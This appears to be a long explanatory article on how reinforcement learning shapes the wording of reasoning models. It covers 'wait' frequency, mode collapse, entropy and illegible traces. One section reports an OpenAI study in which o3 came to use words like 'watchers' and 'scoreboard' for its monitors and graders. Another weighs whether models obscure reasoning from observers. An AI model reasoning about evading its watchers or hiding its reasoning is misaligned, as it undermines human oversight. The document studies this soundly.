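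Kou and colleagues compare this to grammaticalization, the process by which an ordinary word turns into a grammatical marker. The English phrase "going to" once described only movement and now also marks the future. Such words tend to become more frequent and lose some of their form, which fits the missing commas. Kou and colleagues also predicted from the theory that "wait" would settle into a fixed position and spelling. But its position was already fixed before reinforcement learning, and its spelling became more varied. Most of their other predictions failed too, and they don't claim that reinforcement learning is grammaticalization.

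How often Olmo 3 writes "wait" depends heavily on the sampling temperature, which controls how readily a model picks less likely tokens. When Kou and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.6, the final version wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 5.1 for the base model. At the lower temperature, almost a third of the final version's responses reached the length limit.

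The prompt matters as well. When Kou and colleagues tested the final version on physics, chemistry, biology and engineering questions, using a standard prompt with five worked examples, it wrote "wait" only 0.22 times per 1,000 tokens. On simple school arithmetic, without such examples, the rate was 17.1. The worked examples probably gave the model a different style to continue. Although the subject matter also differed, this makes the habit look more like part of a register than a fixed trait of the model.

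### The same word under other recipes

Zero-RL also raised the word's rate in MiMo, from 4.95 to 6.62 uses per 1,000 tokens, but it doesn't always have this effect. Kou and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 base model for 400 steps with their own GRPO recipe and no KL penalty, and the rate fell to 0.81 times that of the base model. The Allen Institute's run had reached 1.58 times the base rate at the same step. When Kou and colleagues used a small KL penalty, the ratio was 0.97 for all responses and 1.13 for those that finished within the length limit. Their rules count this result as undetermined. Some part of the recipe evidently affects the rate, but these runs don't show which part.

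When developers first fine-tuned a model on traces, later reinforcement learning usually changed its use of "wait" much less. In Olmo 3 Think, "wait" rose from 3.9 to 4.5 uses per 1,000 tokens, and the share of uses with a comma recovered from 55.0% to 78.2%. In the 32-billion-parameter version, Olmo 3.1 Think, the rate fell slightly, from 4.5 to 4.2. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning showed a larger rise, from 1.56 to 2.58.

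The most direct test was to put the word into a model that lacked it. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces in which sentences opened with "Wait,", after which the model wrote "wait" 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, it didn't write the word once in about 3 million tokens, although they had predicted that the training would amplify it. Accuracy meanwhile rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

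Kou and colleagues repeated the experiment to check whether response length explained the drop in "Wait". Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the limit of 3,072 tokens and earned no reward, so training also favoured short responses, which might have used the word less. When they raised the limit to 8,192 tokens and looked only at responses that finished, "Wait" still almost disappeared, falling from 7.45 uses per 1,000 tokens to less than 0.01.

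They also fine-tuned a copy of the model on the same traces with "Wait," replaced by "Next,", and about 12% of the uses of "Next," remained after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore reduced the use of both openers, but it reduced "Wait," more.

One possible explanation is that the planted word did nothing useful. Since GRPO doesn't single out the tokens that matter, a word that tends to come before a useful check can spread along with the check. The planted traces were short and used "wait" only to open sentences, so the word may not have led to any checking. It probably led to checking more often in Olmo 3's mid-training traces. This is a guess, because the two models also differed in size, earlier training and how much trace data they had seen.

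### Does "Wait" still signal an error?

As a model writes "Wait" more often, the word may become a weaker sign of a mistake. Kou and colleagues predicted this for Olmo 3's zero-RL run and tested it by planting errors.

For each problem they took a series of correct steps and made a copy with one arithmetic error. The model continued both versions. They then checked whether a revision marker such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually" appeared within two sentences. The hit rate, HR, is the share of versions with an error that led to a marker. The false-alarm rate, FA, is the share of versions without an error that did. Two standard formulas from signal detection theory combine them:

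d′ = z(HR) − z(FA)

c = −½ [z(HR) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the marker separates errors from correct steps, and is 0 if the marker is equally common after both. The criterion, c, measures the model's overall tendency to write the marker, and is lower when that tendency is stronger.

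The Olmo 3 base model wrote "wait" after 47.1% of the planted errors and 19.9% of the correct versions. These rates convert to z-scores of about −0.07 and −0.85, which give a d′ of 0.77 and a c of 0.46. After zero-RL, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%, for a d′ of 1.29 and a c of 0.01. With all revision markers counted, not just "wait", d′ rose from 0.57 to 1.09 and c fell from 0.11 to −0.24.

The prediction was therefore wrong. The model became better at marking errors, but it also wrote the markers more often when nothing was wrong. A single "Wait" is still weak evidence of a mistake if mistakes are rare. If one step in twenty contains an error, then at the rates above, a given "Wait" follows an error about 11% of the time for the base model and 13% after zero-RL.

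Olmo 3 Think showed much smaller changes, and in the 32-billion-parameter version c rose slightly instead of falling. Software that uses "wait" as a sign of doubt would therefore need separate calibration for each model, and perhaps for each stage of training. The planted errors were all arithmetic, so the rates may differ for mistaken assumptions or badly chosen methods.

Kou and colleagues also inserted "Wait," after correct steps to test whether the word itself makes a model revise, but the results are inconclusive. According to a language model acting as judge, the final zero-RL version revised the step 15.3 percentage points more often after "Wait," than after "Next,", compared with 6.7 points for the base model. However, the judge detected only about a quarter of the revisions that human annotators found in a sample of the continuations, and an automatic check for changed values was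 even less reliable.

Judges of this kind can even get the direction of a trend wrong. Annotators labelled 60 sentences from the base model and a late zero-RL version. By their labels, the share of sentences that revised something rose from 1.3% before training to 15.9% after it. By one judge's labels, the share fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, because the judge labelled many sentences in the base model's text as revisions that the annotators did not. A second judge's labels showed a rise, as the annotators' did.

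## Why does reinforcement learning settle on one way of writing?

Reinforcement learning narrows a model's writing because it rewards whole traces. When a trace ends in a correct answer, training makes every token in it more likely, including those that had nothing to do with the answer. A style that accompanies correct answers slightly more often than others therefore becomes a little more likely at each step, and these increases compound. In experiments on small models, one output format became dominant within a single pass through the training questions. There is less evidence about wording. When developers first fine-tune a model on traces, much of the narrowing may happen before reinforcement learning starts.

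### How an idle habit earns reward

After sampling a trace, training changes the model's weights in the direction

Σ A ∇ log π(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The gradient, ∇ log π, is the change in the weights that would make token yₜ more probable after the text before it. The advantage, A, which in plain GRPO is the same for every token of a trace, sets how strongly to apply that change, and a negative A reverses it.

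Training reinforces and discourages a habit about equally if it is as common in incorrect traces as in correct ones. A habit that is more common in correct traces spreads, even if it only accompanies something that helps, as "Wait" does when it comes before a useful check. Training can separate the word from the check only if the model also checks often enough without the word. GRPO does avoid rewarding a style just because the model uses it mainly on easy questions, since it compares solutions to the same question.

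Sometimes most of a rewarded trace has little effect on the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle with a reward for the answer alone. They cut its traces off at successive points, forced an answer each time, and measured how far the probability of the final answer differed from its probability after the full trace. A score near zero on this measure means the answer was in effect fixed before the reasoning began. The score fell during training in 19 of the 40 tasks, and in 18 it ended below 0.1. It reliably rose only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where the traces contributed little by the end of training, a model trained to answer directly did about as well or better.

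### An illustration with two manners

This example uses invented numbers to show how small advantages compound. A model writes 60% of its traces in manner A, which solves 50% of problems, and 40% in manner B, which solves 40%. In each round it tries new problems, keeps only the correct traces, and learns to reproduce the mix of manners among them.

Out of 100 traces, 30 in manner A and 16 in manner B are correct, so A's share of the correct traces is 30/46, or 0.652. In general,

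new share of A = old share of A × (success rate of A / average success rate).

If each round starts from the model the last one produced, and the two success rates stay the same, the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.25 with every round.

| Rounds | Share of A | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 46.0% |
| 1 | 0.652 | 46.5% |
| 5 | 0.821 | 48.2% |
| 10 | 0.933 | 49.3% |
| 20 | 0.992 | 49.9% |

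After twenty rounds, the share of traces written in manner B has fallen from 40% to under 1%, while the model solves only four more problems in every hundred. Training can therefore change a model's manner almost completely while improving its ability only slightly.

The compounding happens only when each round starts from the model the previous round trained. If every round instead samples from the original model and trains a fresh copy of it, A's share is 0.652 after one round and 0.652 after twenty.

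Unlike this simple filter, GRPO also makes failed traces less likely and updates the model in many small steps, but it too shifts the model toward manner A. Before scaling, the average advantage of a trace in manner A is 0.50 − 0.46 = 0.04, and that of a trace in manner B is 0.40 − 0.46 = −0.06.

One manner can take over even if both succeed equally often. Suppose each round keeps 100 correct traces. By chance alone, A's share of those traces will typically differ from its share in the model by about 5 percentage points. The next round starts from the new share, and nothing pulls it back toward the old one. Eventually one manner disappears, after about 135 rounds on average, with a 40% chance that it is A. Larger batches and smaller steps slow this drift.

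*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to the objective of maximising average reward. In the illustration, a model that uses only manner A averages 50%, and any mixture averages less. With equal success rates, a mixture scores the same as either manner alone, so keeping both has no advantage under the objective. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to variance that accumulates over long training, which seems related to this drift.

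### Models with known pretraining data

Few developers publish their pretraining data, so it is usually hard to know which ways of writing a model had learned before reinforcement learning began. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining small models from scratch. They used mathematical documents and up to three collections of worked solutions, each in a format that software can recognise. TinyGSM solves each problem with a Python function that always has the same name, OpenMathInstruct1 puts its code between a pair of tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary prose.

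They then trained the models on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Most runs used PPO, which is older than GRPO and estimates advantages with a second model. A model with 150 million parameters that had seen all three formats switched almost entirely to Python functions within the first pass through the training questions. Its accuracy rose fastest during this switch.

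| Parameters | Formats in pretraining | Format that won |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | All three | Python functions |
| 150 million | Python functions, and tagged code repeated 4 times | Python functions, although only 28% of responses used them at the start |
| 150 million | Python functions, and tagged code repeated 8 times | Tagged code, although it was less accurate at the start |
| 1 billion | All three | Prose, although it was the rarest at the start |
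| 1 billion | Python functions, and tagged code repeated 4 times | Tagged code |

In most runs, the model settled on the format that had been most accurate after pretraining, as the illustration predicts. The illustration misses the exceptions because it holds success rates fixed, whereas a real model improves faster at some formats than at others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model settled on prose because it had the capacity to solve problems that way, and it did end up more accurate than the smaller model.

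The 150-million-parameter run that settled on tagged code is harder to explain, because overall accuracy fell as the better format disappeared. Chance is unlikely to be the cause, because GRPO led to the same outcome from the same pretraining mix. But GRPO was generally less stable. In one GRPO run, the model seemed about to settle on prose, then switched to Python functions while its accuracy temporarily collapsed.

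Reinforcement learning also made a model's writing more uniform within a single format. When Zhao and colleagues pretrained a model on TinyGSM alone, reinforcement learning led more of its functions to open by repeating the question. The model had used two kinds of quotation mark around that text, but it settled on one. This is the closest thing in the study to a stylistic tic, because Python accepts both kinds and the choice is very unlikely to have made the answers more accurate.

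Another method, Expert Iteration, preserved more variety. The model wrote 64 solutions to each question, and Zhao and colleagues removed the wrong ones and the duplicates, then fine-tuned the original model on the rest. The fine-tuned model wrote the next set of solutions, but each round of training started again from the original weights. After three rounds, the model showed only a mild preference for one format, and they attribute this to the restarts. Even with restarts, a format's share could have grown from round to round if fine-tuning had reproduced the mix in the training data exactly, because the latest model wrote that data. Fine-tuning from the original weights probably preserved some of the original mix. Removing duplicates may also have held back the more repetitive formats. However, a model with extra TinyGSM data reached less than 45% accuracy after three rounds of Expert Iteration,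 compared with 60% with PPO.

These were tiny models solving school arithmetic, and code and prose differ much more than "Wait" and "Hmm" do. The result makes it plausible that the same process shapes wording, but doesn't establish it. The experiments on "Wait" also showed that different training recipes can make a word more frequent or eliminate it.

Despite this result, reinforcement learning can do more than amplify what is already there. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a model pretrained on chains of simple symbol-rewriting rules, which means its whole pretraining distribution is known. After training with a reward for the final answer alone, the model solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning on correct samples helped early on, but the gains then levelled off. A model can thus combine old steps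 into a new strategy while its writing becomes more uniform.

### What the KL penalty and sampling can preserve

A KL penalty discourages a model from moving away from its earlier way of writing, but the usual coefficients are small. When Zhao and colleagues raised the coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 under PPO, the 150-million-parameter model still wrote mostly Python functions but kept writing some solutions in prose. Its accuracy was about the same. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts held steady, whereas under the weaker penalty that chance had declined late in training. Removing the penalty made little difference compared with 0.001. Under GRPO, even 0.01 did not prevent the switch to one format, possibly because the GRPO code applied the penalty in a different part of the calculation.

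The illustration shows why a small coefficient does so little. Suppose the model can change only how often it uses each manner, and training maximises the success rate minus β times the KL divergence from the original shares. The best ratio of A to B is then

(0.60 / 0.40) × exp(0.10 / β),

where 0.10 is the gap between the success rates. With β = 0.1, A's share settles at 0.80. With β = 0.01, it exceeds 0.9999. So a gap of ten percentage points eventually overwhelms the stronger of the penalties that Zhao and colleagues used, although a run may stop long before it reaches this limit, and a smaller gap would leave more of manner B. Replacing the reference model during training, as DeepSeek did, weakens the penalty further.

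Sampling temperature also affects how uniform a model's writing looks. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model opens with "Okay" 90% of the time and "First" 10% of the time at temperature 1, lowering the temperature to 0.6 raises the share of "Okay" to about 97.5%. Traces sampled at 0.6 therefore look more uniform than traces sampled at 1. If training also samples at a low temperature, rare openings have fewer chances to earn a reward.

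Raising the temperature afterwards recovers only part of the loss. After the twenty rounds in the illustration, manner B's share is 0.8%. If the choice of manner depends on a single token, a temperature of 1.5 raises that share to about 4%, a tenth of the original. The higher temperature also makes the model more likely to pick a wrong digit during a calculation.

### Entropy and reward

Counting formats requires knowing which formats to look for. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a more general measure, the average token entropy of a model's responses to its training problems. They applied zero-RL without a KL penalty to 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Entropy fell sharply at first, then continued towards zero. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the improvement in performance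 came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps.

Performance R and entropy H followed a simple curve,

R = −a eᴴ + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the data. At zero entropy, R reaches its ceiling, b − a. With invented values of a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, a model with an entropy of 0.5 nats scores 0.31. At 0.1 nats it scores 0.47, and even with no entropy left it can only reach 0.50. Cui and colleagues describe this as a trade of entropy for reward, and argue that further training brings little once the entropy has run out.

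They explain the fall with an approximation for the change in entropy at one position:

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz).

Here Δz is the change in a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if scores tend to rise most for tokens that were already likely. For example, a 90–10 split between "Okay" and "First" has an entropy of 0.33 nats. Entropy falls to 0.20 if a reward for "Okay" makes the split 95–5, and rises to 0.50 if a reward for "First" makes it 80–20. In the experiments the covariance stayed mostly positive, because the models' likely choices also tended to succeed.

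Their two remedies limit how much training updates the tokens with high covariance. Clip-Cov leaves a small random selection of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty only to those with the highest covariance. The team's summary in *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for the training library verl, reports average scores on seven mathematics tests. For Qwen2.5-32B, plain GRPO scored 45.8, Clip-Cov 50.3 and KL-Cov 52.2. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were only about 2 points. Once entropy had levelled off under plain GRPO, it was still more than ten times as high under KL-Cov. These results don't show whether the extra entropy led to varied wording, varied strategies or mistakes.

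Later work supports the explanation for the fall in entropy better than the idea of a fixed trade-off between entropy and performance. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-preserving reinforcement learning*, find that many algorithms of this type naturally reduce entropy as they train. The entropy of a search agent described in *What Broke & Why* (2026) also fell, from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps. But according to *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026), recent theoretical analyses suggest that performance can improve without a drop in entropy.

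Yu, Li and Wu (2026) ran the most direct test in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, training Qwen2.5 models of two sizes with six algorithms. Excluding failed runs, the covariance approximation correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 95.5% of the intervals between saved versions of a model. But entropy did not predict which algorithm would do best. GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early in training, and its models still solved 61% and 71% of the MATH-500 problems. Of the six algorithms, Clip-Cov gave the smaller model the best average accuracy and one of the lowest final entropies. When the larger model was trained with Clip-Cov, its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as its responses ran up to the length limit.

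They ran each combination only once, so the ranking of the algorithms could easily change. Their results are evidence against the idea that every algorithm has to use up entropy to improve the model. The results are still consistent with the curve that Cui and colleagues fitted, which describes training without any measures to control entropy.

### Wording, strategies and the earlier stages

Yu, Li and Wu also give a way to separate the loss of strategies from the loss of wording. Among correct and validly reasoned traces,

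total entropy = entropy of the strategy + average entropy of the traces within a strategy.

Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra half the time and by drawing a diagram the other half, and writes up each solution in one of four equally likely ways. The entropy of its output is ln 8, or 2.08 nats, of which 0.69 comes from the choice of strategy and 1.39 from the wording. If the model settles on one wording for each strategy, the entropy falls to 0.69 nats, but the model still uses both strategies. If it stops using diagrams and keeps all four wordings of the algebra, the entropy falls only to 1.39 nats. Entropy can therefore fall more when a model loses variety in wording than when it loses a strategy.

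In their experiments, every trained model for which they could report a result had lost some of its variety of correct strategies. They did not measure variety of wording within a strategy, which matters most for voice. They also found higher token entropy in failed traces than in successful ones, so some of the usual decline in entropy may reflect a model failing less often. Even so, the high-entropy connecting words, which *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) also identifies, contain plenty of stylistic variety that a model could lose.

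Most of the variety may be lost in fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning starts. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled 16 answers to each prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3, on 15 tasks, and used software to compare the answers' meanings. Fine-tuning on traces removed 62% of the base model's diversity, preference tuning removed another 4%, and reinforcement learning then restored 4%. The zero-RL versions, which apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model, kept 93%.

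The fine-tuning traces came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and Karouzos and colleagues think this narrow source explains the steep loss of diversity. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) finds that diversity of meaning declines further as the number of fine-tuning examples grows. So a model trained to imitate two others could have a uniform voice before reinforcement learning begins.

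The two studies measured different things, which may explain why these figures seem to conflict with the rapid convergence that Zhao and colleagues observed. Karouzos and colleagues removed the traces and analysed only the final answers, and comparing the meanings of answers can miss a change of format. They measured vocabulary and phrasing separately, and found that these became less varied on nearly all tasks during reinforcement learning, even as the meanings became slightly more varied. This is consistent with the reward standardising wording, though the evidence comes only from answers.

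### Narrower writing and narrower character

A model that always solves arithmetic with Python functions has settled on a format, and we learn nothing about its values from that choice or from a learned preference for "Okay" over "First". Neither means that the model's character has narrowed unless it also responds more uniformly to situations that would bring out different personas. Zhao and colleagues' problems included no such situations, and Cui and colleagues averaged entropy over the models' training problems in mathematics and code. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that the entropy a model assigns to the text of prompts falls faster for prompts from the training domain than for others. The narrowing is therefore uneven, and measurements on mathematics problems may overstate how far it extends.

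Reinforcement learning could still amplify a disposition the same way it amplifies a phrase. If persistence or caution leads to more correct answers, training will favour it, and the model may carry it into other conversations. Kindness rarely affects whether a sum is right, so rewarding correct sums does little to select for or against it directly. Training can change such traits as a side effect, though, because every persona uses the same weights.

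Karouzos and colleagues' results on PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, show how hard it is to infer character from uniform output. Olmo 3 Think's answers were 78% less varied in meaning than the base model's. Yet when software checked pairs of its answers for logical conflict, more pairs contradicted each other than agreed. Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model was expressing different points of view or was inconsistent. They also point out that a model's answers can remain varied by these measures after particular viewpoints have disappeared.

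## Why does the wording become clipped or strange?

Rewarding correct answers can make a phrase more common even if it doesn't help produce them. This doesn't explain why some traces omit verbs, or why o3 writes "watchers" and "overshadow" where most models write ordinary English.

Reasoning models' wording can be odd in three ways. Clipped wording drops small words but stays readable, private vocabulary uses a familiar word in an unfamiliar sense, and gibberish strings together unrelated words. The clipped wording probably comes from the notes that people write. o3's vocabulary is the best evidence that meanings drift during reinforcement learning. Some of the best-known gibberish came from a badly hosted copy of a model.

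### The explanations, and what deleting the words would show

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes of strange wording. Several of them imply different results if someone deletes the odd words and lets the model answer from what is left. The same test applies to other researchers' explanations.

| Explanation | How the wording arises | Expected effect of deleting the odd words |
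|---|---|---|
| Pressure for brevity | Training penalises length, so the model packs more meaning into each token | A large fall in accuracy |
| Human shorthand | The model imitates the notes people write while working | The same as deleting ordinary words; writing the notes out in full should do no harm |
| Semantic drift | Nothing in training holds a word to its usual meaning | A fall in accuracy where the word matters, but none if a plain word with the same meaning replaces it |
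| Accidental habit | The reward reinforces everything in a successful trace, useful or not | Little or none |
| Later fine-tuning of the trace | A stage after reinforcement learning disturbs the wording | Little or none, since the model could solve the problems before the words appeared |

1a3orn calls accidental habits spandrels, a term biologists use for by-products of evolution, and compares them to the habit of an athlete who wins in red socks and then wears them to every important game. The explanations can also combine, since a word may start as an accident and later become useful.

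Another of the six causes is that a stretch of nonsense helps the model move on from a failed line of reasoning by pushing it further back in the text. If so, the odd words should come in long blocks, and deleting them should make the model perform somewhat worse. 1a3orn thinks it unlikely that models write strangely to hide their reasoning from people. If they did, their writing should get stranger when they might be observed. But o3 used "marinade", one of its odd words, less in alignment tests (6,943 times as often as in ordinary text) than when answering science questions (8,344 times as often).

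A fall in accuracy after a deletion doesn't show that the deleted words meant anything, which makes the results in the table harder to interpret. The model has to continue from an edited trace that it would not have written, and this can lower its accuracy whatever the deleted words did. Deleting meaningless text could also lower accuracy, because such text can help a model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on a set of mathematics problems with and without filler. The model solved 45% without filler, 51% with counting to 300, 50% with repeated dots, and 51% with 300 words of "lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that designers use to fill a page.

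*Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, an autumn 2025 project from the SPAR research programme, suggests a cleaner test. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of a model on traces with the strange text left in and another on the same traces with it removed, then compare the two. Neither copy would have to continue from a trace edited halfway through.

### Brevity and human shorthand

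Long traces cost money, so developers often add a penalty for length. Under plain GRPO, even a tiny penalty can have a strong effect. Suppose a model solves a question correctly four times out of four. Without a penalty, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. If each token instead subtracts 0.0001 from the reward, and the solutions are 900, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,100 tokens long, the rewards become 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89. GRPO subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, about 0.007, which gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. On questions that the model always gets right, training therefore rewards only brevity, and does so about as strongly as it rewards correctness on other questions.

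DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with a length penalty, and the model's traces do become clipped. One analyst gave it puzzles about the order of events named after animals. New puzzles of this kind are easy to generate, so the model had almost certainly not seen these before. Early in a trace, V3.2 mostly wrote complete sentences. Later it dropped verbs and spaces, writing "1,2,3,4" instead of "1, 2, 3, 4". By two crude counts, forms of "to be" became rarer as a trace went on, and more of the punctuation had no space after it.

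Most of V3.2's abbreviations don't save tokens, which suggests that its clipped wording isn't the start of a new, compressed language. The model shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", but each full word is one token and each abbreviation is two. "Cat" and "Ct" are one token each, as are "Bird" and "Bd". One passage took 92 tokens with the abbreviations and 89 with the names written out.

People abbreviate to save keystrokes, but a language model doesn't type. Its abbreviations make much more sense if it is imitating notes that people wrote in a hurry.

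The occasional Chinese in these traces supports the same conclusion. V3.2 sometimes puts a Chinese word into its English reasoning, even though DeepSeek rewarded it for keeping to one language. The word usually fits, as when the model writes 至少, "at least". But now and then a model's Chinese contains a typing error. One trace had the meaningless 也不知到, which must be a mistake for 也不知道, "don't know either". The last character of each is pronounced *dào*, so someone typing Chinese by sound can easily select the wrong one. Since models don't type, the model presumably learned the mistake from text that people had typed.

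The token counts come from one passage, and the typing errors are rare. Both are good evidence about where the wording came from, but they don't show why the model uses more of it later in a trace. The model may be continuing its own text, so each terse line makes another more likely.

Pressure for brevity may still contribute. Writing "linter complaining" instead of "the linter is complaining" saves tokens, and a length penalty would favour a style that often drops words this way. The model has already learned such a style from people's notes, and can pick up its abbreviations even when they save no tokens. If so, the clipped style is an ordinary register, which people use when working something out for themselves and the model uses in a similar situation.

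Sceptics of the new-language idea add that people rarely invent a language to solve a problem. They invent notation, as with calculus, and add it to the language they already have. Others answer that people have to understand each other, while a trace can earn a reward even if nobody understands it. The objection is fair, but it supports gradual drift better than it supports an efficient code.

Experiments that put direct pressure on length have not produced an efficient code either. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* trained a 7-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output, to answer mathematics problems, with a reward that fell as the response's length moved away from a token budget. After 8,000 examples, the model still used about 270 tokens when the budget was 10. It got 86.5% of the problems right at that budget, compared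 with 88.8% when the budget was 500.

With longer training, the model came closer to its token budget by leaving out most of the calculation. After about 30,000 examples with a budget of 50 tokens, it wrote almost exactly 50. One problem asked how far ahead A finishes in a 200-metre race if A takes 18 seconds and wins by 7 seconds. B takes 25 seconds, so B runs at 8 metres per second and is 56 metres behind when A finishes. The model wrote that it knew the speeds and the time difference, and stated twice that the result was 14 metres.

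The researchers also tried lowering the budget gradually. The model ended up using about 180 tokens per response, but its accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%. Its responses were generally still readable. Larger models may compress their reasoning without losing so much accuracy, and the reward may have been badly designed, as the researchers acknowledge.

Forcing a model to write more than it needs may be the easier way to get strange text. A commenter on the project had trained Qwen3-4B to forecast events, a task so hard for it that its traces kept getting shorter. He then penalised traces that fell outside a target length range. The traces stayed normal with a range of 200 to 1,000 tokens, became strange with 800 to 1,200, and turned into gibberish with a target of about 1,600. The model seems to have padded its traces with whatever did no harm. The only evidence is one surviving trace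 and his recollection, because he had deleted the logs.

### o3's vocabulary

The best evidence of semantic drift comes from an OpenAI study, published in March 2026, that tracked o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In five test scenarios, o3 used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often as training went on, and increasingly used them for something outside the scenario, such as a system that might be monitoring or grading the model. A scoreboard in a game normally shows the players' points, for example, so a model that calls its own grader "the scoreboard" is using the word in a new sense.

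OpenAI had to read many traces to notice that a word like "scoreboard" had taken on a new meaning. Words such as "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows" are easier to find, because software can compare their frequency with that in ordinary web text. "Scoreboard" attracts less attention, and a frequency count can't show that its meaning has changed. Someone reading a single trace could easily take it literally.

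The name "Redwood" changed in a similar way. Redwood Research studies AI safety, but o3 used its name in many contexts connected with deception, evaluation or alignment. In the five scenarios, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognised an evaluation but attributed it to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research. OpenAI suggests that this may not be a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation.

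It isn't clear how much of the shift is a change in meaning, because OpenAI found that o3 also reasoned more about oversight and grading as training went on. Suppose 20 of every 100 uses of "scoreboard" refer to a grader early in training and 80 do so later. The word may have acquired a new meaning, or the model may have used it for graders all along and now mentions them more often. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could look only at passages about grading and check whether "scoreboard" had replaced "grader". All five scenarios were alignment tests, so the results don't show whether words drift in the same way when o3 does mathematics.

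If "watchers" means the people or systems monitoring the model, deleting the word from a sentence about who might check the work removes information. Replacing it with "monitors" should make no difference. Outsiders can't run either test on o3 because OpenAI hasn't released its weights.

The long loops in which o3 repeats "disclaim" and "illusions" seem to have a different origin. Researchers with access to o3's earlier traces report that these loops were far rarer before safety training, which included fine-tuning on traces, while "Redwood" and an odd use of "Myself" were already common. They had not expected safety training to make the traces less readable. They could release only a few complete traces from before that training, so outsiders can't check how large the change was.

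On this account, reinforcement learning led o3 to use some words in its own way, and later fine-tuning caused much of the repetition. Deleting those words might then lower accuracy more than deleting the repetition, which would probably have little effect. Averaging over all the odd wording would hide this difference.

### Gibberish and a faulty host

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose tried to measure how often traces become unreadable. He gave 14 models graduate-level science questions, removing the answer options to make the questions harder. Ten of the models were reasoning models, including six versions of Claude. GPT-4o scored the traces in pieces of about 5,000 characters, giving higher scores to text that was harder to read.

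R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30 and QwQ 3.78. Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible text, mostly late in a trace, and then returned to clear prose for the answer. In one chemistry trace, R1 began by explaining the question in plain English and ended in unrelated words and fragments. DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model as R1, almost never wrote illegible text. Jose concluded that reinforcement learning was the likely cause.

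He then tested whether QwQ used its illegible text. When he cut each trace off where it became illegible and made the model answer, wrong answers increased by 36%. He also sampled 100 traces for each question and checked whether the more legible ones were more often correct. They did better on some questions and worse on others. The average correlation was 0.061, so legibility accounted for less than 0.4% of the variation in correctness.

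Jose took these results to mean that the model uses the strange text in some way but gains no advantage over reasoning in plain English. The tokens might, for instance, cue the next step without stating it. The strange text would then still be an accidental habit, but deleting it would do some harm.

The first result is weaker than it looks, because cutting a trace where it becomes illegible also removes any readable reasoning after that point. Accuracy could therefore fall even if the illegible text did nothing. Jose got similar results when he scored pieces of only 500 characters. Using smaller pieces places the cut more precisely but still removes everything after it.

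The more serious problem was where Jose ran R1. Jose used a service that forwards requests to companies hosting open models. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist (2026) ran the same code on the same 100 questions, with three samples each, but through a different host.

| R1's results | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
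| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

None of the traces from the second host scored above 5. In the original run, 60 traces scored 7 or more, and 42 of those led to wrong answers. On the questions with the least legible original traces, the error rate was 78% with the first host and 48% with the second.

The legibility scores alone are not enough to tell which host was running R1 incorrectly, since the second host's setup might have hidden strangeness that R1 naturally has. But the second host's R1 was more accurate, which makes this unlikely, because it is hard to see how a faulty setup would make a model better at science. Both hosts also appear to have used the same level of compression. DeepSeek itself no longer offers R1, so nobody can compare the two with an official version.

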